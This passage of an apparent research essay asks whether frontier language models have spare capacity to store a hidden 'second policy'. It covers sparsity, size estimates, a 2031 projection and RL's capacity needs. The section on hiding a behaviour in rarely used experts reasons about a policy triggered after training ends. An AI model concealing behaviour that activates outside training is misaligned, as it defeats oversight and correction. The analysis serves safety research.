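Under the scaling law alone, the best sparsity was always the highest the data covered, 67x in one example. But 32 chips could not train a model sparser than 25x in five days with the same amount of useful computation. Choosing a model to suit the cluster gave a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the 67x model could reach in that time. For larger budgets, from 128 to 1,024 chips and from 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between about 12x and 27x and did not rise with the budget. The best number of active parameters rose from about 15 billion to 58 billion on the largest cluster.

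The models in the table, at 16x to 33x, are close to that range. But Sarkar and colleagues had to extrapolate far beyond their training runs, in one case to about 150 times the compute. They tested the ranking by training four models with up to 250 billion parameters. The measured hardware efficiency matched the predicted order, but the two leading models had nearly equal losses by the end of training.

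The limit also depends on how many chips share fast connections. On the hardware in the study, spreading experts across chips helped within a group of eight but hurt beyond it. Kimi recommends serving K3 on systems that connect at least 64 chips. If such systems become normal for training, the best sparsity could rise.

### Memory and reasoning

All these comparisons use loss, which Nakamura and colleagues found to be a poor guide to reasoning in sparse models. They trained 16-layer models at three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 used for each token. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, mainly web text, mathematics and scientific writing.

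With the width and the number of experts per token fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models' error on the correct answers first fell and then rose as the number of experts increased. Models with more active parameters reached a lower minimum error.

The same happened with code. The team trained another set of models mostly on Python. At higher levels of computation per token, the less sparse models wrote correct programs more often, even though the sparser ones had lower training loss.

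The number of training tokens per total parameter also mattered. Reasoning scores peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this corpus, while memory scores kept improving as the ratio fell. At the same ratio, models that used more experts per token still reasoned better. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when there are more experts, each is trained on too little text to learn methods of reasoning. The models would then have more parameters than their data could train, so they would be limited by data rather than capacity.

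Changing the learning rate or the initial weights produced a similar gap between memory and reasoning at equal training loss, so sparsity was not the only possible cause. Better training recipes may therefore recover some of the lost reasoning ability. Nakamura and colleagues also expect that larger corpora could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning.

Some frontier models are near the ratio of 20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 21 tokens per total parameter and Kimi K2 on 16, while V4-Flash trained on 113. If reasoning also peaked at this ratio in large models, giving V4-Pro several times as many experts without more training text would improve its memory but harm its reasoning. There is little evidence that large models peak at the same ratio, because the experiments used a single small corpus for each kind of task.

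Researchers disagree about how far a sparse model can make up for its low computation per token by generating more tokens. Nakamura and colleagues let their models answer each GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Scores rose, but models with too many experts kept their disadvantage. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than less sparse models with the same loss. But writing out the reasoning before answering helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Written reasoning lets each step build on earlier ones, whereas 128 separate answers repeat the same short computation.

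DeepSeek's two models, Flash and Pro, provide evidence at a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash does worse than Pro on tests of knowledge because it has fewer parameters. With a larger reasoning budget, Flash gets comparable results on reasoning tasks but still trails on the hardest agent tasks. Pro has more total and active parameters, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The results still fit the view that longer reasoning can make up for some missing computation, but not for facts the model never stored.

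Mixture-of-experts designs therefore let a model store considerably more but still tightly limit computation per token. This helps with a second policy only to the extent that the policy consists of stored material.

### Hiding a behaviour in rarely used experts

Perhaps a second policy could even be stored in experts that the main task seldom uses. This is an inference from how routing works, since none of these studies looked at which experts store which behaviours.

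In a dense network, weights that store a second policy may disturb ordinary answers, in which case training on ordinary text will change them. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that the router skips for a token doesn't affect the answer for that token and isn't corrected by training on it. If the router chose certain experts only when the second policy should act, the policy would interfere very little with the main task, and training on that task would change the policy very little.

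One expert per layer would provide enough room. The dimensions on Kimi K3's model card imply about 33 million parameters per expert, so one expert in each of its 92 mixture-of-experts layers adds up to 3 billion parameters, a thousandth of the model. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 0.7 bits per parameter for weights rounded to 4 bits. At that rate, those experts could hold about 2 billion bits of facts, a seventh of the researchers' upper estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks together.

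Load balancing makes such idle experts unlikely. If the load in Kimi K3 is even, each expert processes 1.8% of all tokens, or 18 billion out of every trillion. Ordinary text would therefore keep training the same weights that held the second policy. DeepSeek also penalises extreme imbalance within a single text, so a policy that controlled a whole conversation would have to use many experts. However, balancing depends only on the number of tokens, not their content, so an expert could process its share of ordinary text and still respond differently to a rare cue. After training ends, nothing forces the load to stay even on unfamiliar inputs.

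The router would also need to detect the right occasion. It only multiplies x by a set of weights for each expert, so it can use a distinction such as "training is over" only if earlier layers have computed it and represented it in x. That takes active parameters and layers, which are the scarce resource, and the network would have to do it on every token because the occasion could come at any point. It might take few extra parameters and little extra computation if the main task already needs similar information, such as what kind of document the model is reading.

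Attention is a further obstacle because these designs don't divide it into experts, so all of its parameters are used for every token. In the worked example with 128 experts, attention makes up 4% of all parameters but 40% of the active ones. Whatever a hidden expert adds to x has to pass through the later attention layers and shared experts before it can affect the answer, and training on ordinary text constantly updates those parts.

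The hardest thing to explain is how the policy would get into idle experts. Experts learn only from the tokens that the router sends them. If the occasion never comes up in training, they will have no data from which to learn the policy, and weight decay will shrink their weights. If it does come up, training can correct how they respond. A policy learned earlier, from text that later training leaves out, might survive for a while, but load balancing would keep sending other tokens through the same experts.

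These objections are strong against a policy that has certain experts to itself, but much weaker against one spread thinly across many experts that also store ordinary knowledge. The large total number of parameters is therefore a better reason than the existence of rarely used experts to think that a second policy could take up little of the model's capacity.

### Lookup memories

A network can store more parameters with even less extra computation if it finds the ones it needs without computing any scores. The embedding table already works this way. Kimi K3's table, with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, has more than a billion parameters, but the model uses only one row of 7,168 numbers to read a token.

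*DeepSeek-V4* describes a step in the same direction. In the first few layers, a fixed formula replaces the learned router and picks experts from the token's identity. The same token therefore always goes to the same experts, whatever the surrounding text, though the experts still do their usual arithmetic.

A larger lookup memory could store a row for each of many short token sequences, such as names and common phrases. A table with 100 million rows of 1,000 numbers would add 100 billion parameters, of which each token would use 1,000. In January 2026, DeepSeek proposed a memory of this general kind, called conditional memory. Such tables would raise the ratio of stored to active parameters far beyond what mixture-of-experts layers allow, and they could be kept in slower, cheaper memory because the rows needed can be determined in advance.

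A lookup memory suits facts better than policies. The same words retrieve the same row during and after training, so the row alone can't indicate which situation the model is in. If a row held part of a second policy, the rest of the network would have to ignore that part in ordinary use and act on it later, which again takes active parameters. Lookup memory may have a larger indirect effect, because moving facts into a table would free storage in the experts for other things.

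## How large frontier models are and may become

The parameter counts above come from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish counts for their leading models, so anyone asking whether those models have more parameters than they need has to rely on estimates of their size.

Several websites say that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* traces the claim to the website Geeky Gadgets and finds no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic supporting it. Smith's report on gentic.news, which makes the same claim, is labeled "AI-Generated" and cites only a YouTube video. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a summary of the release by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. The figure could be right, but none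 of these reports traces it to anyone who would know.

### Growth up to GPT-4 and the reversal after it

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, describes how model sizes changed up to December 2024. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 within two years, and to about 1.8 trillion (according to rumours) in GPT-4 less than three years later. The trend then reversed, and Erdil estimates that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

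These estimates rely on speed and price, because a smaller model can run faster and more cheaply. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, whereas the older GPT-4 Turbo reached at most 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with an Epoch model of serving costs and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, which suggested that it was larger. The method requires guessing the developer's profit margin, since a high price can mean a large model or a large markup.

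Erdil attributes the reversal partly to heavy demand and long reasoning, which favour small, overtrained models, and partly to synthetic data, which let developers spend compute on better training text instead of more parameters. Models also shrank when developers abandoned the pre-Chinchilla scaling law, which recommended far more parameters for each training token, but that change could only happen once.

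Erdil therefore expected the reversal to end. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can check the first forecast. The largest model with a published parameter count that Erdil mentions is the dense Llama model, with 405 billion. Kimi K3 now has 2.8 trillion, about seven times as many, but it uses only 104 billion of them for each token, about a quarter as many as Llama. Growth in published models since 2024 has therefore greatly increased the number of parameters stored without increasing the computation per token.

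Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* reports a very different estimate, made by the consultancy Omdia, that the largest frontier models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, or just over a quarter in five years. If Omdia counted K3, that rate implies that the largest model of 2021 already had about 2.2 trillion parameters, so the estimate depends heavily on which early model Omdia started from.

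### Estimating size from rare facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI (not the Li of Allen-Zhu and Li), tried to infer a model's size from the facts it can recall. A model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store the year a small town was founded. Since each parameter holds only a few bits, the number of obscure facts a model can recall sets a minimum for its size.

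Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, such as what the capital of Norway is. The hard ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer science researchers. A typical hard question is when Eliot, Maine, was founded. Li sorted the questions by putting them to six landmark models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question goes into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that no landmark answered correctly.

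A model's accuracy A is the average of its scores on the seven tiers. Li fitted a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count N:

A = α·log₁₀(N) + β

Solving for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its accuracy. In the current version of the test, the line is fitted to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and it explains 91% of the variation in their accuracy. Each tenfold increase in size adds only about 16 percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy score that is five points too high doubles the size estimate.

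Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. An earlier study had claimed that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have made models of a given size much better at reasoning, but have not measurably increased the number of rare facts they know.

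In the first version of his paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and his code then raised any negative tier score to zero, although he wrote that it did not. Small models guess a lot, so raising their scores to zero hid how badly they did. Without this change, the accuracy of models below 1 billion parameters fell from around 0.05 to around −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

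The floor made frontier models look larger because it narrowed the gap in accuracy between small and large models. A lead of 0.1 in accuracy meant a model nearly five times as large on Li's original line, but only about 2.3 times as large without the floor. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't endorse the lower figure either, and take the size of the change as a sign that the method is unreliable.

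Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days. He listed ten ways of scoring and fitting the same answers, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, and he agreed that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

His other findings held up in every check that Sturgeon and Chan ran. Recall rises with the logarithm of model size, models of a given size have not improved at recall over time, and total parameters predict recall better than active ones do. In Li's current fit to mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters 41%. The critics note that this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have similar active counts. In a more direct comparison, a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts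 about as well as a dense model of that size, and much better than a dense one with 37 billion. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's small experiments and supports using total parameters to measure storage in real models.

Li's revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers, so the floor makes no difference. It also drops 89 faulty questions, and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters and that Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The rumoured 10 trillion falls just inside the second range. Even these wide ranges may be too narrow, because almost no open-weight models above a trillion parameters were available for the fit. The method also makes large errors on models whose size is known. It estimates 18 billion parameters for a Llama 4 model that has 109 billion, and 490 billion for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion.

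Size estimates are too low for models that refuse to answer when unsure. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the estimate for Opus 4.6, probably because it refuses far more questions. On 78 of the questions, the number of models that answered correctly correlated strongly (0.77) with views of the relevant Wikipedia page, so a model trained on less trivia will also appear smaller. One commenter on Sturgeon and Chan's post expects such underestimates to grow as developers rely more on synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

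### A projection to 2031

In 2026, one forecaster estimated the largest model a leading laboratory could train and serve in each year up to 2031, using announced hardware and assumptions about training.

The serving limit comes from how quickly chips can read their memory. Developers spread a very large model over several racks, each containing many chips joined by fast connections, and every token passes through every rack in turn. The forecaster assumes that weights fill half the memory and stored data about earlier tokens fills the rest. If reading a rack's whole memory takes time t, one pass through m racks takes at least (m + 1)·t/2.

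A model that produces three tokens per pass must finish each pass within 37.5 milliseconds to write 80 tokens per second. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra racks take about 13 milliseconds to read 110 terabytes, so four of them could work in sequence. If 4-bit weights filled half of their memory, the four racks could hold up to 442 trillion parameters. By the same reasoning, a model running on the racks available in 2026 could have at most 20 to 27 trillion.

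Training compute sets a tighter limit on model size in the three years considered here. The forecaster assumes that a laboratory trains its largest model for three months, using 300 megawatts of computing hardware in 2026, 3 gigawatts in 2028 and 11 gigawatts in 2031. The forecaster also assumes that the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is 120 at 8x sparsity and 240 at 30x. These assumptions imply 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens for the 2028 model at 30x sparsity.

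But the forecaster assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, perhaps half of them text. The 2028 model would therefore have 4.5 times too little data. The projection splits this shortfall equally between repetition and size, multiplying both the number of epochs and the number of active parameters by 2.1, the square root of 4.5. That gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total. Whenever data is short, the whole calculation reduces to

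N_active = (C/6)^(3/4) / (q^(1/4) · U^(1/2))

where C is training compute, q is the best ratio of tokens to active parameters and U is the number of unique tokens.

The last two columns of the table apply the two capacity figures from earlier to this one forecaster's assumptions, and are not part of the projection. Those figures are 3.6 bits per parameter for random tokens and 0.7 bits per parameter for facts after the parameters are rounded to 4 bits.

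| Model year | Training compute (operations) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Storable bits per unique token, at 3.6 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 160 trillion | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 200 trillion | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 200 trillion | 3.9 | 25 | 4.9 |

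The 10 trillion parameters forecast for 2026 are what the assumed compute would support. The forecaster only guesses that Mythos 5 is that model, so the forecast does not confirm the rumour about its size. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027* adds that Elon Musk has claimed that Claude Opus has 5 trillion parameters, and that Opus costs half as much as Mythos 5 per input token. The prices suggest at most that Mythos 5 is twice the size of Opus, so they would fit 2 and 4 trillion parameters just as well as 5 and 10 trillion.

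### Whether such models would have storage to spare

Text has roughly 2.6 bits of unpredictability per token, so the 2026 model could store less than a tenth of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 2028 model could store all of its training text and have 40% of its capacity left. At 0.7 bits per parameter, it could store about a third. The 2031 model could store all of its training text at either figure.

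The higher figure is probably the better guide to whether training selects against a second policy, because the projection assumes 8-bit arithmetic in training and 4-bit weights only in use. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts before the weights were rounded, the 2028 model could store 2.4 bits per token, almost enough for a verbatim copy. But networks need to see text many times to fill their capacity, and the 2028 model would see each passage only about twice, so much of its capacity could stay unused even if the text contained enough information to fill it.

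Parameters also become less limiting by the other measures. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the parameter share of reducible loss falls from 52% in 2026 to 34% in 2028 and 26% in 2031 if total parameters are used, and from 69% to 63% and 53% if active parameters are used. These percentages are probably too high because they are calculated as if repeated tokens were new. The law was also fitted to models thousands of times smaller, so the downward trend is more believable than the percentages themselves. Computation per token would grow about 37-fold between 2026 and 2031, whereas only storage has grown in open-weight models since 2024.

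Commenters raised several objections to the projection. One suggested using a newer scaling law, Farseer, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. The forecaster replied that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10^21 operations, about a seven-millionth of the compute projected for 2028, and kept the ratio fixed. This choice matters little, because doubling the ratio lowers the number of active parameters by only 16%.

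The same commenter pointed out that nobody outside the labs knows how much data they have, and that images, video and code collected from users could add a great deal. This objection is more damaging because more data makes the best model smaller and also gives it more to store, so doubling U cuts the storage per unique token by a factor of 2.8.

The two also disagreed about sparsity. The commenter favoured very sparse models, while the forecaster argued that such models need more tokens per active parameter, so scarce data hurts them more. The commenter came to find this fairly convincing, but the argument also counts against the projection's jump from 8x to 30x sparsity. Sarkar and colleagues' best designs for large clusters had 12x to 27x sparsity. The table below changes one assumption at a time and gives the storable bits per unique token at 3.6 bits per parameter.

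| Assumption | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| As projected | 4.3 | 25 |
| 400 trillion unique tokens | 1.5 | 9 |
| 8x sparsity | 1.3 | 8 |
| More epochs make up the whole data shortfall | 2.0 | 7 |

Any one of these changes brings the 2028 model below 2.6 bits per token. So would a hardware delay, and one commenter mentioned a report that Nvidia's larger racks will arrive late. On the racks expected for 2027, the serving limit is 83 trillion parameters, or 1.5 bits per token. The 2031 model stays well above 2.6 bits per token after each change in the table, though at 0.7 bits per parameter all three changes would bring it below. If training compute grows as the forecaster assumes, spare storage is plausible by 2031 but doubtful in 2028.

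Customers may not be willing to pay for such models. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to use. He guessed that most customers would do better with long reasoning from a model with 1 to 10 trillion. The forecaster estimates that the 240-trillion-parameter model would cost $46 per million output tokens to serve. Much of the gap arises because Erdil scaled up the whole of GPT-4 fiftyfold on 2024 hardware, while the forecaster's model uses one in thirty of its parameters for each token and runs on 2028 hardware.

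Very large models look affordable under the forecaster's figure, but that figure depends on the same 30x sparsity that produces the surplus of storage. With 8x sparsity, the 2028 model would have about 75 trillion total parameters and 9.4 trillion active ones, so it would store less and cost more to run.

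## How much capacity reinforcement learning needs

The storage estimates so far compare a network's capacity with the text used in pretraining. Developers then train the model further, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat what worked in its successful attempts at tasks. Most of the evidence suggests that RL needs very little capacity. If it needed a lot, it could use up whatever capacity a very large model has left after pretraining.

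How much capacity reinforcement learning (RL) needs matters because unintended goals may form during RL. RL trains a model to get results, not just to predict text, and some ways of getting results may not be what the trainers wanted. A second policy that first appears during RL has to fit into a network that pretraining has already partly filled, so the relevant limit may be the capacity left after pretraining.

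### RL's share of training compute

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training reasoning models then improved post-training so much that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance, which would raise post-training's share of the cost from 1% to 9%.

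GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, because doing the same with one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had. The growth of RL therefore held back parameter counts at first, but Epoch expected this to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. After that, RL can keep growing only if the whole training budget grows.

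Some specialised models have already used more compute in post-training than their base models used in pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes one such model, built for coding. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and RL made up 85% of total compute. "Additional training" may include further pretraining on code, so RL's share could be much lower. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on an open base model, and a company that pretrains its own general model may divide its compute differently.

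*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives unusually detailed figures for a general model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the model's RL. Each RL step used about 25,000 attempts, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

The size of this share depends on whether one counts money or operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, because RL spends much of its time generating text. If we take the middle of those ranges and of Epoch's range of hardware prices, MiMo's RL cost about 14% as much as its pretraining but used only about 7% as many operations. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

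Nobody has settled how large RL's share of the training budget should be. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fitted curves to small models, found that RL should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL first rises and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

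Outsiders don't know the current shares at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that major laboratories don't usually publish even the number of tokens per attempt. There are signs of heavy spending, though. In an essay for Epoch's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces and tests in which models practise.

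### One bit per episode

Even if reinforcement learning (RL) uses a large share of training compute, it does not necessarily need a large share of the model's weights. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward. The usual RL methods for language models, called policy gradients, make everything the model wrote in an episode more likely if the episode went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

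Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), whose lead author is John Schulman, uses this procedure to limit how much a model can learn from an episode. The update to the weights is

G = S · Adv

S is the change that would make the model's own answer more likely. It depends on the model and on what the model wrote, but not on whether the answer was right. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the episode went than expected. Any information in the update about which answers earn rewards must come through Adv, and it is at most one bit if the reward is only pass or fail.

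An episode carries a whole bit only if the model succeeds half the time. With a probability of success p, it carries

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model's chance of success, p, is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from it. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that RL yields much less information per sample than supervised learning for most of training, and needs far more compute for each sample.

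A billion episodes would thus carry at most a billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, those would fit in about 280 million parameters, or 0.03% of a trillion-parameter model. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, the same bits would take 500 million parameters, or 0.05%.

A billion episodes is also more than known runs have used. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million episodes. Xiaomi's spending implies roughly 10 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, to within a factor of about three. A billion episodes as long as MiMo's would take nearly six times as much compute as MiMo's pretraining.

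However, this argument limits only how much a model can learn about the reward, not how many parameters it needs to act on what it has learned. Someone with the original model, the same tasks, the training program and its random seed could reconstruct the final model from the list of rewards, but only by repeating the whole run. A network can't repeat its training every time it answers a question, so it has to store the results. Finzi and colleagues illustrated this problem with AlphaZero, whose short rules lead to a large network. Counting bits therefore makes it plausible that RL needs little capacity, but doesn't prove it.

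### Training with very small updates

Researchers can test the claim more directly by limiting how many numbers RL may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + γBA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and γ is a constant. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A is a single row. After training, the developer can add γBA to W, so the finished model has no more parameters than before.

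Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of mathematics problems. It compared adapters of various ranks with training all the weights, and searched for the best learning rate for each. Rank-1 adapters matched full training. On the harder set, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information at one bit per attempt. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters.

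The result held in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, where models with adapters learned to backtrack and check their own work just as models did when all their parameters were trained. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the dataset was too large for them, so they did have a limit, but RL did not reach it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. (John Morris also led the study behind the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter.) Their method finds the main directions in which each existing weight matrix acts, and trains only a few numbers that mix them:

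W′ = W + U·S·(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )·Vᵀ

U, S and V come from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% with only 13 trainable parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, while the RL run included 90,000 attempts, so even one bit per attempt would have supplied far more information than the model needed to store.

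The next table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K. The scores for no training and for training all weights come from an earlier study, so small differences mean little.

| Qwen2.5 model | No RL | About 200 parameters | About 400–500 | About 100,000 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| 7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
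| 7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the gain from full RL for 7B-Instruct, but only 29% for 7B-Math. Even training 100,352 parameters gave 80% for 7B-Math. That model gained the most from full RL, which suggests that small updates capture a smaller share of the gain when there is more to learn. But 100,352 parameters are only about one in 76,000 of the model's total.

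Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the model already contains the knowledge and that RL mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer answers. If so, training 13 parameters selects a problem-solving method that pretraining has already stored in billions of weights.

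*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models trained with ordinary RL to the three base models they came from. The base models answered mathematics problems, and the researchers checked which token the RL-trained version would have chosen at each position. The two versions differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. The RL version's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

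The researchers also replaced the base model's token with the RL version's choice wherever the two differed, and recovered exactly the RL version's score. The match is unsurprising, because copying every differing choice reproduces the RL version's answer almost by definition. The low rate of disagreement is more informative, though it still amounts to 10 to 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, which is enough to change the course of an argument.

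Their test of capacity is more convincing. They trained rank-32 adapters on the base models to imitate the RL versions, using only 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models and matched the RL versions' accuracy on two mathematics tests. This is a much looser limit than 13 parameters, since 0.27% of 7 billion is about 19 million. But the adapters were copying the results of unrestricted RL, so the test addresses the worry that full RL might have found a larger solution than an adapter can.

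### Facts that RL cannot store

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random tokens, as in the 3.6-bit study. Adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the weights were trained. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, Thinking Machines Lab's 3-million-parameter adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the 320,000 that its RL run could supply.

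Tan and colleagues then trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, either by supervised training on correct answers or by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. They mixed ordinary questions with questions about secrets, such as a made-up user's code. Nothing in the question revealed the code, so the model could answer only from memory.

Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none of either. Under GRPO, the model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. Even when a two-digit code came up most often, the model got at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts right, which was too few to learn the code.

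Supervised training and GRPO reached similar accuracy on three-digit addition, which the base model already got right 77% of the time. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. RL can therefore store particular answers when the model already produces them often, because each rewarded attempt contains the whole answer. But it could not teach the model something the model hardly ever tried.

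The same should apply to a second policy. RL can strengthen a policy that appears in the model's attempts and earns rewards, but it can't directly strengthen one that never appears. If the model already stores the policy, a small update may be enough to change when the model uses it, much as an update of 13 numbers redirected skills the model already had.

### Longer tasks, richer feedback and new skills

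Most of these experiments trained models with at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics, which the models were often fairly good at already. The Qwen2.5 models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to reach the same performance. Frontier RL covers many more skills, and each may need its own update. Even so, a 3-million-parameter adapter for each of 10,000 skills would add up to 30 billion parameters, or 3% of the size of a trillion-parameter model.

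Richer feedback could raise the requirement further. For coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* describes a grader that compares the solutions in each group of 16 instead of giving equal credit to every solution that passes the tests. A complete ranking of 16 solutions carries 44 bits, or 2.8 bits per episode. For a billion episodes, that raises the upper limit on the capacity needed from 0.03% to 0.08% of a trillion parameters.

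Separate feedback on each step would matter more. With a thousand independent pass-or-fail judgements per episode, a billion episodes could provide up to a trillion bits, enough to fill 280 billion parameters. In practice the steps of a task are closely related, so the judgements would provide much less information, but the total would not necessarily be negligible. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that trained the model to predict what its environment does next could extract more information from each episode.

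Supervised training on successful transcripts gives the model something to learn from every token. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss of language models at around 1 bit per token. At that rate, a million transcripts of 130,000 tokens each would contain up to 130 billion bits, the same amount as 130 billion pass-or-fail episodes. Memorising the transcripts word for word would take 36 billion parameters. Learning only what is useful in them should take far fewer, and a model's own transcripts would contain less that is new to it. But developers often combine supervised training with RL, so post-training as a whole can need much more capacity than RL alone. Xiaomi, for example, trained MiMo on transcripts of agents at work before starting its large RL run.

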